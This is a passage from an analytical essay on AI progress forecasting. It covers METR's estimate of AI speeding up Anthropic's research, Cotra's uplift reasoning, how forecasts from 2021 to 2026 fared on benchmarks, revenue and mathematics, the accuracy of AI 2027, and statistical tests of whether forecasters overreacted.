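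The AI Futures Project had not expected so large a speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its previous rate, counting 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

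The team then reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All the authors settled on 2027 as the likely year and named METR's report as the biggest reason. Kokotajlo's estimate had shifted by at least a year since August.

### Cotra's inference

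Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out the uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra reasons that effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training computation. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute (half of 3, plus half of 1, is 2). If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

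Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance does not give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour required grows with the square of the speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour required keeps rising even if the pace does not. After several months of faster research, Cotra puts the present uplift in labour at very roughly tenfold.

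An uplift of ten, as Cotra uses the term, is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. This would speed up research more than a tenfold increase in staff, because large teams lose time to coordination. If better AI continues to speed up AI development, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which Cotra says matches her estimate surprisingly well, but the match only weakly supports her estimate. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and because people are known to have difficulty answering such questions accurately. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more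 productive*, Greenblatt considered even a fourfold uplift very unlikely, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timeline if he came to believe it.

The required uplift depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments have equal weight. Wiblin reads Anthropic's documents on its Mythos model as a sign that the company considers computing power the more important input by some margin. If labour had only a third of the weight, the required uplift would be the cube of the acceleration, or between 8 and 27, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. That could mean that Anthropic's researchers are working extremely fast, or that the acceleration in the first step is too high.

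### Evidence for a smaller speed-up

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case 1.9 could still be a fair estimate for the company.

Much of November's surprise depends on choosing the higher of the two numbers. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is roughly the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra's first two steps would then imply a labour uplift of between two and three, instead of four to nine.

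Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report is therefore weaker evidence against a general speed-up than it first appeared, although DeepMind may simply have been some months behind Anthropic.

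In July, before METR's assessment, Wiblin gave a different explanation for Anthropic's fast progress. Mythos Preview had brought roughly six months of progress in three, but over the next two months the pace seemed to return to normal, even though Anthropic's staff were using the model in their research. Mythos was probably a much larger model that Anthropic had trained from scratch, and scaling laws predict a jump from that alone. Wiblin added that a further acceleration in the next release would be a big deal.

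Mowshowitz argues that METR's data on unreleased Anthropic models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace of progress. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but it is smaller than METR's headline figure and based on only a handful of points.

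Wiblin's main reservation was about messy work, where success is hard to define and feedback is slow. The research company Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a test consisting of month-long office projects, the best model completed everything in a project only about 3% of the time.

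AI had improved at messy tasks, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", as Wiblin puts it, but nobody could tell whether the gap between messy and clean tasks was closing. The gap also matters for AI research, because choosing what to investigate is messier than writing code. Anthropic reported that Mythos suggested a better research direction than the company's researchers in 64% of selected cases where they thought they had gone wrong, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well.

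### Data and mood

Forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 even though AI progress had not slowed. Using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Lifland moved his AGI median about three and a half years later, and almost all the reasons he gave were changes to his own models. METR's trial was the main outside evidence he cited. Greenblatt was responding to data, but only because he had expected even faster progress.

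The Metaculus median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Most of that move could be the effect of a year passing without AGI, though 80,000 Hours takes it as a fair reflection of the industry's mood. Suppose forecasters had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, and the date by which they gave it a 75% chance was eight years after the median, as it was at another point in early 2025. Once the year passed without AGI, the median would move about a year and a half later even if their outlook hadn't changed. A change in mood would then explain less than a year of the shift.

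In December 2025 programmers changed their minds about AI within weeks, but Kokotajlo and Lifland did not update their forecasts until April 2026, when they had new measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive, and by rough arithmetic that accounts for about a third of his shift. The views of most experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed less. Their ratings of AI's impact on Silver's scale moved by no more than one level between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

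The shift of November 2026 came mainly from a single piece of evidence and from trust in METR's reading of data that the public could not see. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts warned superintelligence might arrive the next year. Mowshowitz updated only slightly, because he had already believed the people inside AI companies who had been saying for months that their private information pointed to short timelines.

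## Were forecasters too slow?

AI did better than forecasters expected on most questions about its abilities that have resolved since 2021, and forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were much more accurate, and forecasters overestimated a few things, such as public concern about AI. Nearly all the median dates forecast for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Short-range forecasts are the best evidence on whether forecasters were too slow, but drawing conclusions about AGI from them takes some care.

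### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model of the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had predicted for 2025. Steinhardt had found even their prediction for 2025 surprisingly high. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. The MATH and MMLU results were both outside their 90% intervals. They came close on video recognition, and were slightly too optimistic about how accurately image classifiers would label pictures altered to fool them.

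The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google published on the day the forecasts were for. Had it appeared a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But their forecast for the following year would still have been much too low, since they expected 21% by June 2023 and the score was 69.6%.

The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, so perhaps the entrants didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The team gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

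Some forecasters corrected themselves quickly. Steinhardt scored the next round of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In July 2022 he had listed the ways models might improve over the following year and estimated how much each would add. The MATH result was slightly below his forecast and the MMLU result slightly above, both well within his range. Metaculus was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, although they had an extra month of information.

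The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also took place in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Four of these were about AI's abilities, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
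|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are poor results, but they shouldn't count as four separate failures. The same progress in language models produced all four outcomes, so anyone who doubted language models in 2022 was likely to miss every one. The superforecasters also started from old information. In the first stage of the tournament, around the time Minerva reached 50% on MATH, they were 95% confident that the 2024 score would be no higher than 55%.

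These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not slow to expect progress in general. They thought green hydrogen would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

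Metaculus has a similarly mixed early record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions and found no overall tendency to underestimate or overestimate progress. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures matter for AI, since one tracked a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the launch of GPT-4.

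### Predictions for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Two of the starting scores changed during that time because OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI reports the results.

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
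|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
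| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than most people did. Their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, except for a large miss on Cybench and a smaller one in the other direction on SWE-bench Verified. Their other forecasts were less accurate. Revenue was nearly double what they predicted, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted.

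The forecast for FrontierMath was less accurate than it looks, because two errors nearly cancelled out. People who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, and people who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. An Epoch AI researcher had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and later thought he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome four times out of five. About 87% of the intervals for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, which is slightly cautious. The share was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue.

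Some respondents had underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would hide high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. OpenAI also raised its rating of how much its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance. Many respondents had argued that models couldn't invent a new threat, but the rating could also rise if models gave real help to people with basic training.

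Cotra came third in the survey. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion, barely half the actual figure.

### Predictions for 2026

AI progress in 2026 exceeded even fairly bullish forecasts. Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in August 2025, and has scored his predictions alongside those of other panellists. The table combines some of his results with forecasts by LEAP's experts and by AI researchers.

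| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 2025 | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | major open mathematics problem solved in about 2054 | September 2026 |

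Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most panellists', so most panellists were further off. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted that the FrontierMath score would be 40% a year before the date for which Todd predicted 32%. Evidently it was possible to forecast that benchmark well, at least for people who expected rapid progress.

LEAP's superforecasters also thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, though his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

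Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. The Millennium Prize forecast was one. Another came from the researchers surveyed in 2023, who expected AI to start proving theorems publishable in top journals in about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI was proving results of that standard by the summer of 2026. That October, OpenAI released more than 100 solutions, including a result that the mathematician Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

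More recent forecasts were closer but still late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question is still unresolved because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so those forecasters could still score better than they would if the solution alone counted. Todd had given only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving very hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

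Cotra's forecasts for 2026 went out of date even faster. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be at least 15 hours. The record was then just under five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra was calling her forecast "much too conservative" and guessing more than 100 hours instead. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very rough (its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours), but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

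In January Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of doing each of five easier ones by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If she was well calibrated, AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. In August she reviewed the list in Planned Obsolescence. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but had not organised a 100-guest wedding or made a film fit for a festival.

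That is close to the total Cotra had expected for December, with four and a half months left. She judges that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautions that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### How *AI 2027* compares

*AI 2027* made many dated, checkable predictions, and on the whole they were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would. They found in February 2026 that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

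Progress fell most clearly short on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's estimated speedup of research was also behind the prediction, mostly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the time they wrote the scenario.

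The overall figure depends on how one weights the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so a plain average of all 15 gives 75% instead. The result for time horizons depends on whether one uses the graph that the team published, which was drawn incorrectly. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.

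By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their overall estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This meant that progress was two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after its publication. If that pace held, the events the scenario describes for the end of 2027 would happen between May 2028 and March 2029. The pace might not hold. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later, but METR's autumn report on Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted.

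An error of a few months is small compared with most of the other errors in this record. The scenario was also too slow in places. For example, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It has been one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers thought it was wildly aggressive.

### Why the forecasts fell short

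One common mistake is to extend an S-shaped curve in a straight line. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. A simple way to model this is to assume that the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, double at regular intervals. Starting from 2%, the score then goes

2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%

Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4%, and so expected two more points each time, would predict 20% at the end of this series. Todd says he made this mistake in his earlier forecasts because he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

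The same curve can also make people too optimistic. Some of the AI Digest's respondents argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified, then at 72%, were on the steep part of the curve and would soon be near 90%. Progress slowed earlier than they expected, and Epoch AI could find no clear reason.

The forecasters' predictions for MATH over the four years, 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, imply that the odds of a correct answer roughly double each year, so straight-line thinking doesn't explain their miss in 2022. Minerva raised the odds nearly 14-fold. Few people had yet tried to make language models good at mathematics, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and the forecasters should have given a much wider range.

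Outdated starting figures caused further errors. The AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated number accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the forecast and the actual revenue of $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than respondents expected.

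Many forecasters also expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. In January 2026, Cotra similarly started from the long-run trend in time horizons, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised this to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. A doubling time of four months would have given about 35 hours.

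The LEAP experts' forecast for time horizons looks like the same mistake. In late April 2026 they started from 1.5 hours and predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or about one every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. At the four-month pace Kokotajlo was using by then, the horizon would have passed six hours. The 1.5-hour starting point was also out of date, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when METR published the score of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

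In early 2025, when only a handful of models had followed the faster trend, it was reasonable to expect a return to the old one. That expectation became harder to defend as more models stayed on the faster trend. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both this expectation and his straight-line thinking, and he says his forecasts improved.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt identified a different error. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks with cheap, automatic checks as on METR's tasks. By March 2026 he thought it was about 20 times as long. An AI can write a set of tests for such a task and keep fixing its work until the tests pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Companies can also easily train models on these tasks. Greenblatt hadn't properly accounted for the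 combined effect of these two advantages. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check automatically, because researchers need to score them. If AI is unusually good at those tasks, forecasters could badly underestimate benchmark scores and still be roughly right about how soon AI will do everything else.

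The AI Digest's survey is a rough test of whether people with short timelines understand AI progress better. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The later group scored slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with participants' views on long-term risks. Neither result is decisive. Few of the survey's respondents had very long timelines (90% expected HLMI by 2040), and one year is a short test.

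Forecasters can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much progress towards AGI they think a high benchmark score indicates. Even if AI beat all of Erdil's benchmark forecasts, he might have little reason to change his AGI date.

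How much forecasters should shorten their timelines after underestimating benchmark progress depends on how much of the remaining progress toward AGI the benchmarks measure. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 20 years, then learns that AI is passing milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. If benchmarks measure all the remaining progress, and the faster pace lasts, her wait falls to between 13 and 15 years. If half of the wait is for abilities that benchmarks don't measure, and those are developing no faster than she expected, it falls only to about 17 or 18 years.

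Some evidence suggests that such abilities are lagging. Greenblatt finds that AI's judgement in unclear situations is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to work through a task, and that weak judgement was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies the point to METR's report on Anthropic. A measured speed-up in AI research doesn't settle the argument over timelines, because people with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect.

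Easy benchmarks don't explain all of the forecasters' misses. Revenue depends on customers finding AI useful, and even the bullish respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated it by almost half. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure, but AI companies' customers also spent far more than forecasters expected. This is evidence against the common view, put forward by Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive when people with short timelines predict but useful only when people with long timelines predict.

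Cautious forecasts have done better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This is compatible with the surge in revenue, because $100 billion a year is still small compared with the output of a large economy. But the lack of a large effect doesn't support the view that AGI must be close because benchmark scores have risen quickly.

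The case that long-range forecasts were too slow is therefore strongest for people who based their dates on benchmarks or mathematics. Researchers who expected AGI late because they thought AI was decades from solving major open problems have lost that reason, while those who expected it late because AI can't yet run a wedding still have theirs. A more direct test will come in 2030, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance. The superforecasters gave it 1%, less than half the chance they gave to the Olympiad gold.

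## Did some forecasters overreact?

Most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, but a series of forecasts can still be checked for consistency. Too many large swings in a forecaster's timeline suggest that she is giving each piece of news too much weight. She can still shorten her timeline, lengthen it and shorten it again without overreacting, since evidence for a shorter timeline may be followed by evidence for a longer one.

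### The expected-value rule

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks there is a 30% chance that next month's models will be good enough to raise this to 45%. Otherwise her figure must fall to some lower value x:

20% = 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × x

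This makes x about 9%. If she planned to stay at 20% after disappointing models, her average forecast for next month would be 27.5%, so that should already be her forecast today.

She can still know which way her estimate will probably move. In this example, there is a 70% chance that it will fall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election will probably be surer after reading the newspaper, but the 1% chance of a huge fall in confidence balances the likely small rise. Under the rule, she should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

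Carlsmith's main worry is that people wait to change their estimates until they see things they already expect to see. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems existed, although he knew he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warranted when he saw them. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon afterwards.

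ChatGPT gave Bengio a good reason to shorten his timeline, because he found its command of language completely unexpected. A researcher who in 2021 had confidently expected something like it by 2023 would have had little reason to shorten hers.

Carlsmith also warns against defending an old forecast just to stay consistent. If it was wrong, he thinks it is better to "just say oops". A suspiciously large revision therefore shows that at least one of the two forecasts was probably bad, but not which one. In 2023, AI researchers moved their HLMI date forward by 13 years. They may have been overreacting to ChatGPT or catching up with evidence they had neglected. Forecasters' record of underestimating AI progress on benchmarks and in mathematics makes the second explanation more likely.

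### A test for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test that needs no judgement about what the news meant. They compare two quantities:

movement = the sum of (each change in p)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at a forecast of 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster follows the expected-value rule, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. In the example above, her expected movement is 0.3 × 0.25² + 0.7 × 0.107², or about 0.027. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16 and falls to an average of 0.133, also a drop of about 0.027. Since uncertainty reaches zero once the outcome is clear, total movement should on average equal the uncertainty at the start.

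Now suppose her probability goes from 20% to 45%, then to 25%, then to 50%. Her movement is 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.165, which is more than the 0.16 of uncertainty she started with. She has already moved more than she should have expected to by the time she learned the answer, and she is less certain than when she began.

This one path proves little, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone betting that two coin tosses will both be heads. If the first is heads and the second tails, her probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0%. Her movement is 0.31, well above her starting uncertainty of 0.19, even though she made no mistake. Their formula implies that a path starting at 20% would need movement of about 2.2 before anyone could reject rational updating at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 40 swings of the average size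 above. The formula is conservative, and they suspect the true threshold is lower.

The test is much stronger with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. Modest overreaction therefore seems normal, even among people in a forecasting tournament.

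### Why median dates can break the rule

The expected-value rule applies to averages, so a median date doesn't have to follow it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and next year's evidence will settle which. Her median is now 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2060, with a weighted average of 2042, so her median will move 12 years later on average even if she has made no mistake.

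Her mean date does follow the rule, because it is 2042 now and will still be 2042 on average next year. But a mean is no use to a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that even large swings in a mean can be rational if the possible values are spread widely enough, and the possible dates for AGI are spread over decades or centuries.

Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview recorded before his April update, Lifland gave medians of about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances accumulate, so the later median moves further back.

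Uncertainty about the date can also grow as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should fall on average over the following year, but might rise if timelines lengthened, because the probability would be spread over more years.

### What the test finds in the published record

The test works best on a series of probabilities that one person gave over time for the same milestone by the same date. Few forecasters publish such a series, but three can be roughly reconstructed.

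| Forecaster | Event | Probability over time | Movement | Starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 | 25%, 15%, 26% | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Metaculus | AGI by April 2030 | 42%, 30%, 50% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI by the end of 2027 | about 50%, 20%, 35–65% | 0.11–0.29 | 0.25 |

Greenblatt's series of forecasts is the clearest. In early 2026 he wrote for Redwood Research that his probability of full automation was slightly below 30%, and he specified perhaps 26% in a footnote. By Carlsmith's limit, a forecaster at 15% can assign up to a 58% chance to one day reaching 26%, so the rise was not extraordinary.

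The first two Metaculus figures are straight-line estimates from the published 25% and 50% dates for January 2025 and February 2026. Kokotajlo's first figure comes from his January 2025 median of 2027, and his second from Lifland's recollection in the AXRP interview. The last figure is the range across all the AI Futures Project's authors in November 2026, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

None of the three forecasters ended much more certain than they began, so nearly all of the movement in their forecasts counts as excess. But Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on less than 3 units of total movement, and these three series contain less than 0.4 in total. The series are not independent, because all three forecasters were reacting to the same models. The readings are also months apart, so they leave out any swings in between. The Metaculus figures may also reflect changes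 in who is answering, a problem that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* avoids by tracking individuals.

Over a longer period, the AI Futures Project's forecasters seem more likely to have reacted too slowly than to have overreacted. According to the project, Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 (for transformative AI), then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. A median tends to drift later when nothing happens, so five moves in a row towards earlier dates suggest that he kept giving the evidence too little weight, or that AI kept surprising him. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, a period that included GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

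### Predictions that missed their dates

The clearest examples of overconfidence come from company leaders. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a critical 2025 post addressed to the effective altruism movement, notes that Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by September. AI did not come close to that share across the industry. Amodei replied that the prediction was true inside Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and when pressed, he added that this was "on many teams, not uniformly, everywhere". By October 2026, AI was also writing most of Google's production code. Amodei was right about the direction, but his date was much too early for companies in general.

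According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That prediction is still open, but given the limits METR found in its autumn assessment, progress would have to be very fast for it to come true on time.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* finds it suspicious that Amodei said "2-3 years" in 2023 and again about 20 months later. The second forecast was for a more demanding milestone, but even for the same milestone, predicting the same number of years again isn't always a mistake. If a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived, their median forecast will stay about two and a half years away until it does.

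But she can't explain away a long run of misses as bad luck. The same commenter says that Elon Musk has predicted almost every year since 2015 that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous within about a year. If each prediction had deserved a 50% chance, the probability of ten misses in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

*AI 2027* did not make this kind of mistake, but many readers thought it had. Inc's headline on the later revision said Kokotajlo had predicted that AI "would end humanity in 2027". The AI Futures Project says it was never confident about any particular year. Some newspapers also attributed the new model's default dates to Kokotajlo, although those dates were based on Lifland's inputs.

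The AI 2027 team contributed to the confusion. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. He thinks the title helped focus attention on the date more than the team had expected. The 2025 post mocks the result as "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029". But in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo both still thought 2028 or 2029 was the most likely time for AGI, so their view of the most likely date had changed much less than the headlines implied.

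### The case for longer timelines

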